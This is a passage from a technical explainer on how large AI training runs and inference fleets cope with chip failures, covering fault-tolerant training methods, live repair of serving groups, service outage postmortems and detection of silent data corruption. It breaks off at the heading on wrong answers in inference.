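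Salpekar and colleagues tried this once at full scale, on about 98,000 Nvidia H100 chips in four buildings, with 12 replicas of 8,192 chips. FT-HSDP did not slow normal running. They then killed one replica and let it rejoin. They report that FT-HSDP cuts the total stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. They calculated the 80% for a failure every 18 minutes. With S = 3, R = 10 and G = 12, each failure wastes about 3.6 minutes of the cluster's time instead of 10.

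The three-minute figure seems to assume fixes that Meta had not yet tested at that scale. In the test, the run stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. A power-smoothing feature and a software bug each added 45 seconds to the first stall, and Meta has since found remedies for both. With the measured stalls, effective time would be about 72%.

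Other assumptions work against FT-HSDP. The comparison leaves out repeated work. An ordinary restart repeats an average of 17 minutes of training if Meta saves every 100 steps, while FT-HSDP repeats one step because the surviving replicas still hold the current state. The assumed failure rate is also somewhat high. At the rate of the Llama 405B run, the formula gives 88% for FT-HSDP and 67% for a synchronous run. At the rate of Meta's later 32,000-chip job, it gives 93% and 80%.

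Smaller replicas would leave fewer chips idle after a failure, but their main drawback is that each chip needs more memory. Every replica must hold the full training state, so halving the number of chips in a replica doubles what each one has to store. Meta moves some of the optimizer state to CPU memory to make room, and fetching it back takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte.

Training on less data in some steps might also harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 chips, with mixture-of-experts models that use three billion parameters for each token, trained on 500 billion tokens. After 200 billion tokens, the researchers began removing replicas at various rates. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at a time, twice every 11,000 steps, and kept them out for 4,000 steps. The error fluctuated more in the short term, but the final error and the scores on coding, reasoning,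 maths and general text did not differ noticeably from those of a run without failures. Multiplying the learning rate (the size of each update) by √(healthy replicas/total replicas) smoothed the fluctuations.

Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that a result from 256 chips may not carry over to 100,000. But the test removed replicas for thousands of steps, while a 10-minute repair lasts only about 30 steps, so outages in a real run should be easier to handle in that respect.

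### Letting groups train independently

FT-HSDP still combines gradients at every step, so a fault in one replica briefly stops the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), Google tried to remove that dependence by dividing the chips into "learners". Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data and never waits for the others.

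The method builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which groups train separately for H steps before comparing results. If θ is the shared set of weights at the last merge and θₘ is what learner m has reached since, the learner's contribution is the difference

Δₘ = θ − θₘ.

DiLoCo averages these differences and treats the result as a gradient, which a separate "outer" optimizer uses to update θ. The simplest outer optimizer just averages the learners' weights, but adding momentum from earlier merges gives a much better model. The original DiLoCo sends far less data than ordinary training, but every learner must still take part in every merge.

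In the decoupled version, a central program called the syncer does the merging. It runs on CPUs, which are more stable than AI chips. In the experiments, the syncer merges one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. A merge may take up to two steps, and the learners keep training in the meantime. When a learner receives a merged fragment, it replaces its own version.

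The syncer merges once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The quorum is one in most of the experiments. A learner that is down gets a weight of zero, and the others get weights based on how much text they have processed since their last update.

A quorum of one keeps everything moving but can waste good work, because the syncer may merge a single learner's progress moments before the others report. So after reaching the quorum it waits a little longer, for a grace window that has to fit into the spare time:

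slack = 2 × step time − time to reach quorum − time to merge.

If a step takes 20 seconds, the quorum arrives after 8 and merging takes 12, there are 20 seconds to spare. The syncer can use part of that time to include more learners without delaying any of them.

The grace window matters a lot. Douillard and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of TPU, so some learners were slower than others. Waiting for all eight gave a goodput of 84%. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

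After a short outage, a learner resumes from its slightly outdated weights, and the merges gradually bring it up to date. After a long one, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, then applies the merges it missed while copying.

#### The simulated failures

The experiments used on the order of 1,000 real chips. To imitate larger clusters, a simulator generated a log of random failures and repairs, and the real training run followed the log, shrinking its batches in proportion to the simulated losses. The goodput figures therefore come from a model of a cluster, not from a cluster:

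| Design | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, no elasticity | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Eight learners on 1.2 million chips do as well as a single elastic group on 150,000 (both 88%), because each learner has 150,000 chips and loses time only to its own failures. The "zero global downtime" claimed in the paper's abstract means only that at least one learner is always working, so a cluster can meet that standard with most of its chips idle.

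The simulation assumes that each chip causes an interruption once a year, nearly six times the rate in the Llama 405B run. That means a failure every 3.5 minutes at 150,000 chips and every 13 seconds at 2.4 million. At the Llama rate, a 150,000-chip cluster would have a failure about every 20 minutes, and it would take around 860,000 chips to match the failure rate in the left-hand column. But the simulated cluster restarts faster. It loses 28% of its time with a failure every 3.5 minutes, or about one minute per failure, compared with the 10 minutes Meta measured. So the 72% can't be compared directly with Meta's 44%. The table is good evidence that separating the groups helps, but weaker evidence of how much time a real cluster would save.

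#### Model quality and bandwidth

Decoupled DiLoCo used eight learners to train a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with simulated failures among 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. An elastic synchronous run with the same failures scored 69.7 and 59.4, and a run without failures scored 70.1 and 58.7. In its announcement of the method, Google DeepMind (2026) reports overall averages of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional training.

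These tests might miss small losses. After further training to follow instructions, the model from the failure-ridden run scored 3 points lower than the conventional one on a test of general knowledge and 5 points higher on school maths. Differences of that size in both directions suggest that the scores are quite noisy.

Declining model quality seems to limit the number of learners. In a small model trained without failures, going from 8 learners to 16 cut the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Part of the difficulty is that the learners' contributions point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the average of M contributions of length L has a length of only L/√M, or a quarter of L with 16 learners. Douillard and colleagues prevent this shrinkage by averaging the lengths and directions separately. Without that correction, the score was 28.2. They expect larger models and more training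 data to reduce the remaining loss. With eight learners, a small model was slightly behind conventional training at 26 billion tokens but slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion.

The bandwidth savings are much clearer. In one simulated case, conventional training needed 104 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.7. Google also actually trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one datacenter, while conventional training over the same links was more than 10 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a conventional run across regions would reserve more bandwidth.

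Google DeepMind describes the method as practical for production-level training, but a frontier model would be a much bigger test of both quality and speed than the 12-billion-parameter run. The method makes training harder to reproduce, because timing and chance determine which learners each merge includes. The syncer logs these events so that engineers can replay a run exactly.

### Keeping every batch complete

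Elasticity, FT-HSDP and Decoupled DiLoCo all allow some steps to use less data. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every update complete by assigning each share of the batch to several groups, so that if one group fails, another can compute the missing gradient.

Plain replication with three copies triples the work because every group computes three shares at every step. SPARe has each group compute only the first share on its list as long as nothing has failed. The lists are staggered so that these first shares cover the whole batch. After a failure, SPARe reorders the surviving groups' lists to cover the batch again with as little extra work as possible.

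The run needs a full restart only when all the groups holding some share have failed. Suppose there are N shares and N groups, and r groups hold each share. After k random failures, the chance that a particular share has lost all its holders is about (k/N)ʳ, so the expected number of lost shares is N(k/N)ʳ. This reaches one when

k ≈ N^(1 − 1/r).

Lee and colleagues' more exact formula gives a slightly lower figure: about 250 failures before a restart, with 600 groups and eight holders per share.

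The SPARe paper tests its method only in simulation, with 600,000 chips, a failure every five minutes and restarts that take an hour. Training with checkpoints alone made almost no progress. With 600 groups, SPARe took 2.49 times as long as a run without failures, compared with 4.27 times for the best version of plain replication. Across the three group sizes tested, SPARe cut training time by 40–52% relative to replication.

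Taking 2.49 times as long is still a very large slowdown. If k of the N groups are lost, the remaining N − k must compute all N shares, so at least one group has to compute N/(N − k) shares, rounded up. After a single failure among 600 groups, at least one group has to compute two shares while the others wait, so every step takes about twice as long until the next full restart.

A run that dropped the missing share would lose one six-hundredth of its data and keep its speed. Lee and colleagues compare SPARe with replication and checkpoints but not with this option. Their simulation assumes that surviving groups can re-form their connections in a tenth of a second, and if that is possible, dropping the share would barely disrupt the run. SPARe makes sense only if the batch must stay complete, and the quality tests by Meta and Google give little reason to think it must.

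### What has to stay in lockstep

In all of these designs, individual chips still depend on one another. An FT-HSDP replica is a synchronous job on 8,192 chips, and one fault still takes all of them out of the run until the replica restarts. A Decoupled DiLoCo learner is a smaller version of a conventional run. If 2.4 million chips were split among eight learners, each would have 300,000, three times as many as Meta's whole cluster.

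Groups could be much smaller than this, but each must still hold the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state. For Llama 405B, at 16 bytes per parameter, these fill about 81 chips of 80 gigabytes, before counting activations. Within a group, tensor parallelism makes chips depend on one another in every layer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that one failed chip makes its whole scale-up domain, the set of chips joined by very fast links, less usable for tensor parallelism. The same number of failures therefore disables a larger share of a cluster built from 72-chip racks than of one built from eight-chip servers. In a simulation with three times the Llama failure rate and hardware repairs lasting three to five days, the usable share of the cluster dropped to 80%.

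For short interruptions, though, the length of the stall now matters more than group size. In Meta's calculation, going from 12 replicas to an unlimited number would raise effective time only from 80% to 83%, because the three-minute stall would remain. Cutting the stall to half a minute, close to what Google reports for Gemini 2.5, would raise effective time to 93% with the same 12 replicas.

Most of training's sensitivity to short interruptions is therefore a design choice. A synchronous run with a 10-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes loses 56% of its time. FT-HSDP would remove about two-thirds of that loss, or nearly nine-tenths if each stall lasted half a minute. The old design persisted because it is simple, reproducible and good enough at 10,000 or even 30,000 chips. Google gave up part of that design in a production run and still trained synchronously.

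It is much harder to remove the need for a large group of working chips that depend on one another. The recovery figures also hold only if a failed group soon comes back, after a repair or with a replacement chip. FT-HSDP can keep training with 11 replicas while the twelfth restarts, but if no chip is available to complete the twelfth, the operator has to rearrange that replica's other 8,191 chips or leave them idle.

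## What happens when a chip fails in an inference fleet?

In a simple inference fleet, each node of eight chips holds one replica of the model, and a gateway spreads requests over, say, 100 replicas. If a chip fails, its replica stops responding. The gateway stops sending requests to that replica and retries the interrupted ones on others, which rebuild the lost caches from the text of each conversation. The other 99 replicas keep running, so the fleet loses 1% of its capacity.

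Each of those 99 gets about 1% more work, so the operator needs only a little spare capacity. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) cites an average uptime of 99.5% for GPU nodes, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. If nodes fail independently, a fleet of 100 has half a node down on average, and five or more down only about 0.016% of the time. An operator with four spare replicas would almost never run short because of random node failures.

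Small fleets have less room to absorb a failure. Cao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LUMEN*, simulated four replicas of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and made one fail, which left the other three with a third more work each. The average wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.16 seconds to 4.69, and each later token took 225 milliseconds instead of 139. Only 2.7% of the requests in the affected period had been running on the failed replica. The rest were slow to start mainly because they queued behind redirected traffic. Cao and colleagues found a similar slowdown with 64 replicas, but they made a quarter of them fail at once. Losing one of 64 would give the others less than 2% more work.

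LUMEN, the system they built, speeds up recovery in three ways. During normal operation, it copies each request's KV cache to the main memory of another replica's server, choosing a replica that is likely to have time for recovery work. After a failure, it sends each interrupted request to the replica with the copy, unless that replica is overloaded and the request has little saved work to lose. The failed replica also loads a small "draft" model first, so that before the full model has reloaded, it can predict the next few tokens for a busy replica, which can check several predictions in a single pass. With four replicas of a 32-billion-parameter model, LUMEN halved recovery time compared with a plain restart and cut the average wait for the first token by 44%. The cache copies can take up to 160 gigabytes of server memory per replica.

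### Losing one chip out of eight

When one chip fails, the seven healthy chips in its group normally go out of service too, because all eight compute every layer together through tensor parallelism. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the other seven working by adapting nonuniform tensor parallelism, which other researchers had proposed for training.

Attention, the part of each layer that uses information from earlier tokens, is the hard part to split among the remaining chips. Its work and its KV cache are divided into a small number of units called heads. Llama 70B has eight key-value heads, so a replica with eight chips puts one on each. If a chip fails, one of the remaining seven has to handle two heads while the others wait, so attention can take twice as long. That chip's memory also fills up first, which limits how many requests the whole replica can accept.

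FailSafe gives each of the seven chips one head and a copy of the eighth. Each chip computes the eighth head only for its own share of the requests. FailSafe also rotates the assignment of heads from layer to layer to even out memory use. For example, if three chips share four heads without rotation, one chip stores two heads' worth of cache in every layer. With rotation, each chip stores an average of 4/3 heads' worth per layer, so the replica has room for 2 ÷ 4/3 = 1.5 times as much cache.

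Recomputing the lost caches took more than 20 seconds in one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, so FailSafe keeps a backup of them in the server's main memory, which survives a GPU fault. They tested it on a server with eight H100 chips, using records of real faults. FailSafe achieved up to twice the throughput of standard fault handling and recovered up to about 100 times faster. It still performed well with three of the eight chips out of service.

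The remaining chips must have enough memory for the whole model. Llama 70B takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits easily on five 80-gigabyte chips. Llama 405B takes 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, just over the 400 that five chips hold, so it could keep running after two of eight chips failed but not after three.

### Why one chip can disable a group of hundreds

Operators often spread the experts of the largest mixture-of-experts models over many more chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, says that one decoding group uses 320 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 for StepFun's own model, and that the smaller group is more reliable. DeepSeek-V3 can fit in the memory of far fewer than 320 chips, and Sun and colleagues ran its decoding on 32. But larger groups use the hardware more efficiently, because each chip holds fewer experts and processes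 bigger batches for each one.

Larger groups also fail more often. At the rate of the Llama 405B training run (one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours), an eight-chip replica would be interrupted about every 260 days, a group of 32 chips every 65 days, and a group of 320 every 6.5 days.

Sun and colleagues explain why losing one chip stops the whole group. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the chips wait for results from those that hold the chosen experts. As in training, the communication software has a fixed list of participants, so it keeps waiting for messages from the failed chip. If any experts existed only on that chip, the group can't skip them, because it would then be running a different model. GPUs also save time by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, called a CUDA graph, which has the old participants and expert locations built into it.

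The usual remedy is to restart the group, which means loading the model, warming up the software and recording the graphs again. This took 348 seconds in Sun and colleagues' test.

A full restart also needs a full set of working nodes. If each node is up 99.5% of the time and there are no spares, a group that needs four nodes would be unable to run 2% of the time. A group that needs 40 nodes, or 320 chips, would be unable to run about 18% of the time, which matches how often Zhang and colleagues estimate at least one node is down in a deployment like DeepSeek's.

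### Repairing a group while it runs

Sun and colleagues built a system called EEP that changes which chips are in the group without restarting it. Each chip's memory holds a table that lists the other chips and marks which are active. The recorded operations read the table each time they run, so EEP can edit the table and keep the recording. If a chip waits more than a second for a message, it marks the sender as inactive and continues without it.

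EEP then restores the missing experts. If a surviving chip has a copy of a lost expert, EEP uses it there or copies it to another chip. Otherwise it loads the expert from a backup in the servers' main memory. The backup took up 167.5 gigabytes on each of four servers. Meanwhile, the failed chip restarts on its own, loads its weights and makes its own recording. The other chips add it back between two passes through the model.

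To test this, the researchers killed the program running on one of the 32 chips. Service paused for 11 seconds for the repair and another 8 when the chip rejoined, though their more detailed traces show a second pause of only 4 seconds. Throughput returned to 95% of its earlier level within 52 seconds. When up to 16 chips failed at once, no pause exceeded 21 seconds. When nothing failed, throughput stayed within 4.4% of a standard system's.

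Killing a program leaves the chip intact, so the program could restart immediately. If the chip had broken, the group would have had to run on 31 chips until a replacement arrived. The first pause should be similar in both cases, since EEP reacts to missing messages whatever the cause. EEP doesn't save requests in progress when the chip fails, so users' software has to send them again.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) adds failure recovery to another serving system, xDeepServe, and notes that there is little research on recovery in inference compared with training.

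Zhang and colleagues' system, Tarragon, avoids most of the pause by running attention and experts on separate chips. An expert's output depends only on its weights and the data it has just received, so any chip with the same expert can redo the calculation. Tarragon keeps idle "shadow" copies of experts in spare memory. If an expert chip stops responding, the attention chips resend their data to a chip with a copy.

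Attention chips are harder to replace because they hold the KV caches. Tarragon sends each new piece of cache to a separate store when the network is quiet. When an attention chip fails, other attention chips load its requests' caches from the store and continue from the last saved token.

In a test on 16 chips with Mixtral-8×7B, a fairly small mixture-of-experts model, one failure stalled a conventional system for about 64 seconds. Tarragon stalled for 0.4 seconds when an attention chip failed and 0.3 seconds when an expert chip failed. Without failures, its speed was within 2.8% of the conventional system's. The test used an extra server for the cache store.

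Zhang and colleagues also estimate how long a conventional system stalls when an attention chip fails:

T = T_w + L·t_pre + [(i − 1)L + ℓ]·t_dec

Here T_w is the time to restart the program on the chip, L is the number of layers in the model, and t_pre and t_dec are the times per layer for reading the prompt and for producing one token. The failure occurs at layer ℓ of token i. The measured values were 18.5 seconds for T_w, 2.18 milliseconds for t_pre and 0.85 milliseconds for t_dec. With Mixtral's 32 layers, a failure at the thousandth token would cause a stall of about 46 seconds, including 27 seconds for regenerating the earlier tokens one at a time.

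Those 27 seconds are mostly avoidable, because the earlier tokens already exist as text. A replica can process them in parallel as if they were part of the prompt, as the plain restart in Cao and colleagues' experiments does. But the 18.5-second restart alone is more than 40 times as long as Tarragon's stall.

### Comparing the lost chip time

A failure that idles N chips for a time R wastes N × R of chip time. The table applies this to a training run on 100,000 chips and to inference groups of two sizes. The FT-HSDP rows use Meta's 12 replicas and count both the time every chip is stalled and the extra time the failed replica takes to return.

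| Case | Idle time | Chip-hours lost per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, 100,000 chips | 10 minutes | 16,700 |
| Training with FT-HSDP | 3 minutes for all chips, 7 more for one replica | 6,000 |
| Training with FT-HSDP and a shorter stall | 30 seconds for all chips, 9.5 more minutes for one replica | 2,200 |
| Inference group of 320 chips, full restart | 348 seconds | 31 |
| Inference group of 32 chips, full restart | 348 seconds | 3.1 |
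| Inference group of 32 chips, live repair | 19 seconds | 0.17 |

One failure in the synchronous run wastes about 5,400 times as much chip time as restarting a 32-chip group, and about 540 times as much as restarting a 320-chip group. FT-HSDP cuts the 320-chip ratio to about 190. The 320-chip figure assumes that the larger group restarts as quickly as the 32-chip group Sun and colleagues measured, which may be optimistic.

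An inference fleet of 100,000 chips has as many chip failures as a training run of that size if the failure rate per chip is the same. The share of time lost is NλR, where N is the number of chips that stop together, λ is the failure rate per chip, and R is how long the chips stay stopped after each failure. At Llama 405B's failure rate, synchronous training loses about 33% of its time and FT-HSDP about 12%. The inference fleet loses 0.06% with groups of 320 chips and 0.006% with groups of 32. Adding groups to the fleet doesn't change these percentages, but adding chips to a synchronous run increases N and therefore the share of time lost.

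The training figures leave out repeated work, which would take another 25,000 chip-hours per failure on average in a synchronous run with checkpoints half an hour apart. The inference figures leave out any wait for hardware. If a 320-chip group stood idle for three days while a technician repaired one node, it would lose 23,000 chip-hours, more than the training run loses in its ten-minute stall. An operator can avoid this wait by keeping a spare node, taking one from another group or using live repair.

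Chip-hours also don't measure the effect on users. A ten-minute stop in training delays the finished model by ten minutes, but when an inference group stops for six minutes, its users get errors or long delays unless other groups have room for them. Sub-second recovery can therefore be worthwhile in inference even though it saves very little chip time.

### How often hardware takes AI services down

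Hardware faults cause a small share of serious incidents in the inference services that researchers have studied. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 severe incidents at a large Microsoft service between April and June 2025. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, caused 94 of them (60%), mostly through timeouts and running out of resources under load. Infrastructure caused 31 (20%), but that category includes mistakes such as wrong deployment settings. Faulty nodes caused about six incidents (4%), and adding failures in the communication ring between nodes brings the share to about 7%.

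Some hardware faults might look like software failures, but the researchers' classification rules should catch many of them. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up on the same incidents by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, explains that an incident counts as infrastructure if the engine runs out of resources because of faulty nodes.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that hardware played a larger role in severe incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. They attributed 17.8% of these incidents to infrastructure maintenance, a category that includes worn-out GPUs, and another 9.4% to networks and storage. Configuration problems caused 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%. The sample includes services for customizing models as well as inference.

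Hardware accounts for a much larger share of failures in studies that include training. It was the confirmed or suspected cause of about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to Llama 405B's training. In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,300 incidents in Microsoft's GPU clusters between April 2023 and March 2024 and traced 52% to GPUs, though they don't separate training from inference.

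The gap probably exists because retries and spare replicas usually keep chip failures in inference fleets from becoming severe incidents. In the 2025 study, 150 of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular deployed model. These studies can't confirm this explanation, because they count different kinds of incident and the two on AI services don't report how many chips were running. They show what share of serious incidents hardware causes, but not how often a given number of chips will cause one.

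### Parts that all the replicas share

The calculation for 100 replicas assumed that they fail independently. But replicas in a fleet often share a gateway, databases, a network, a power supply and management software, and a fault in any of these can stop many replicas or cut users off from them. Several large outages at OpenAI happened this way.

The routing system, including the gateway, is an obvious weak point. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a routing error on September 3, 2026 that locked some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour. On the same day, Grok, formerly an xAI service and now part of SpaceXAI, had disruptions lasting up to three and a half hours, and the company confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center. Anthropic's Claude models also had an infrastructure failure that morning. Nobody has confirmed a common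 cause.

A database failure can also block access to working models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, reports that on November 21, 2026, a single maintenance job took down both read-only copies of a database that OpenAI uses to check users' identities. At the peak, three-quarters of requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface (API) failed.

A power failure at one cloud datacenter on December 26, 2024 had an even larger effect, because it took down databases in that region. OpenAI (2024) reported error rates above 90% for ChatGPT and several other products. OpenAI had copies of the databases elsewhere, but switching a whole region over to them required manual work by the cloud provider. The text completions API was unaffected, so at least some of the company's models were still running and reachable.

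Network faults can cut off a whole region. On July 23, 2026, a provider's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended. OpenAI shifted traffic away from the affected region, but the provider's automatic defenses against attacks then began dropping traffic in other regions. The disruption lasted nearly seven hours (OpenAI, 2026).

Software that operators install on every node can also make the nodes fail together. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected a large number of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%, and full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers. An earlier outage, in December 2024, began with a new monitoring system. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT &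 Sora Facing Issues*, thousands of nodes ran resource-intensive operations at the same time and overwhelmed the software that manages its clusters. Nearly all of OpenAI's services were down for about four hours.

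## Why does a chip that computes wrongly matter more in training?

When a chip crashes, its job stops and the operator knows something is wrong. But some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers without raising an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. A wrong number in inference ends up in an answer, while in training it can end up in the model's weights and affect every answer the model later gives.

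These faults often come from small defects in the silicon that show up only at certain temperatures, voltages or input values. Meta puts their rate at about one per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the better-known problem of random bit flips. In 2023, Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption would affect its training every week or two.

A newer count from ByteDance is similar. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents from 13 faulty chips in 35 million chip-hours of monitored training. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 chips, or every 19 hours on 100,000. Ordinary interruptions in the Llama 405B run were about 40 times as frequent per chip as these incidents. But only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

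### From one chip to every weight

Suppose a chip gets one multiplication wrong during a training step. The wrong value passes through the remaining layers and distorts the gradient that the chip computes on the way back. When the replicas add up their gradients, the total includes the error e:

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N + e.

Every replica receives the same wrong total and computes the same wrong weights, so comparing the replicas afterwards doesn't reveal the error. The next checkpoint also contains the error, and restarting from it brings the error back.

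Some errors are easy to notice. If a calculation produces a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation), every sum that includes it is also NaN, and one gradient exchange spreads it to all the replicas. Errors that look like ordinary numbers are more dangerous because training carries on.

Adam limits the immediate harm from a very large gradient error. The error adds (1 − β₁)e to the average m and (1 − β₂)e² to the average v, so the weight initially moves in proportion to

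m/√v ≈ (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂),

however large e is. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, this is about 0.45, which is no more than an ordinary step. But v shrinks by only 5% a step, and until it recovers, that weight barely learns. After an error 1,000 times the usual gradient, recovery takes about 200 steps.

Later steps can also undo some of the damage, depending on where the error occurred. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped bits while training two models with fewer than 140 million parameters. Errors in most parts of the forward pass sharply raised the loss (the measure of prediction error), which then mostly recovered. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

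### Training on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's checks. They trained the same model on each faulty node and on a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on healthy hardware. The errors never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the gradient. During training from scratch, the loss looked normal on every faulty node, even as the weights drifted away from those on the healthy one.

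Weight drift alone doesn't mean a model is worse. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most nodes, even though the nodes' error rates were very different. In fine-tuning, most faulty nodes changed no more of the model's answers than reshuffling the training data did. But one model fine-tuned on a faulty node scored zero on a test where the healthy node's model scored 91%. Its loss had spiked near the end of training, leaving no time to recover.

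In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases by simulating permanent faults. They first simulated the circuits of an Nvidia H100 with one point stuck at 0 or 1, and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then carried out 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, reproducing the patterns that the chip's own error detection misses. Each run used 16 chips, one of them faulty, and the fault took effect at each step with a fixed probability.

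Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) within 1% of normal. Faults that occurred in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, and damage appeared at 5% and above. Even when the fault occurred at every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of those runs had perplexities of at least 192.

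The harm depended most on which calculation went wrong. Errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, because the run averages them with the other 15 chips' gradients and Adam smooths them over many steps. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that pass from layer to layer, caused crashes in up to about 60% of runs. Tyagi and colleagues explain that these errors spread before the chips exchange gradients. Averaging still dilutes them, but by then one wrong value may have distorted the gradients of many layers.

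The number format also mattered. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never finished with a damaged model. Crashing may be the better way to fail, because the operator then knows to go back to a checkpoint.

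These results probably make training look somewhat too robust. Some of the larger models with near-normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests. Frontier models are also more than a thousand times as large, and their clusters can contain several faulty chips at once.

### Finding the faulty machine

Numerical errors and silent corruption interrupted Meta's 32,000-chip job 37 times, and Salpekar and colleagues traced these interruptions to seven of about 4,000 servers. Each investigation took from several hours to multiple days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion, all in one expert of one layer, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. If the run used Adam, a bad gradient could hardly have caused such a jump, so the error was probably in the optimizer's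 arithmetic or the stored weights.

The job must have kept running during some of this work. At the reported interruption rate, its 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days of running, and a loss of 3–5% of that is only two to four days. Much of the harm was therefore the engineers' lost time and the risk of training on bad weights in the meantime.

Meta has since built a test that runs the same short training job on individual servers and compares their checkpoints. Healthy chips can normally give slightly different results because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. Meta gives every server the same data and makes every operation deterministic, so a server whose checkpoint differs from the others is probably faulty.

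A short test can easily miss a rare fault. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective chips at ByteDance and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such chips. When the chips repeated the calculation that had exposed them, some gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million tries. In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and six had loss spikes at varying steps.

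ByteDance therefore replays the real training job. Its system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between pipeline stages. Within 100 steps, it identifies the group of machines containing the fault. Training resumes without that group in under an hour, and engineers then take up to another hour to find the faulty chip. Making training deterministic changes its speed by less than 0.01%, and recording the fingerprints slows it by 1–4%.

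Stopping 10,000 chips for an hour loses 10,000 chip-hours, six times as much as a ten-minute restart. Older replay methods can use far more. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a chip with an error rate of 0.01% would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run. By the time anyone noticed the problem, at least ten checkpoints would contain errors.

Checking continuously would catch errors sooner. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a "shadow" replica that repeats another replica's work at each step and compares the gradients. In a run with 12 replicas, this would need about 8% more chips. If the replica to check were chosen at random each step and the faulty chip made errors in a fraction r of steps, detection would take 12/r steps on average. At 20 seconds a step, that is four minutes if the fault causes errors in every step, but nearly seven hours if it causes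 them in 1% of steps.

Lei and colleagues found a cheaper way. To check the product of two matrices, A and B, their system uses the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same totals with far less work than repeating the multiplication. Ma and colleagues had found such checksums unreliable. Lei and colleagues got them to work by calculating the totals before the chip rounds its results to 16 bits. Their system also uses the fact that training often computes the same values twice to save memory, and checks that both results match. It slowed production training by 0.86%, equivalent to 86 chips in a cluster of 10,000. On eight machines with known faults, it detected all eight, while the vendor's tests found two. The comparison favours the new system, though, because all eight had already passed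 offline tests before entering service.

An error caught early also takes little computation to repair. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that recomputing the latest step was enough to limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Wrong answers in inference

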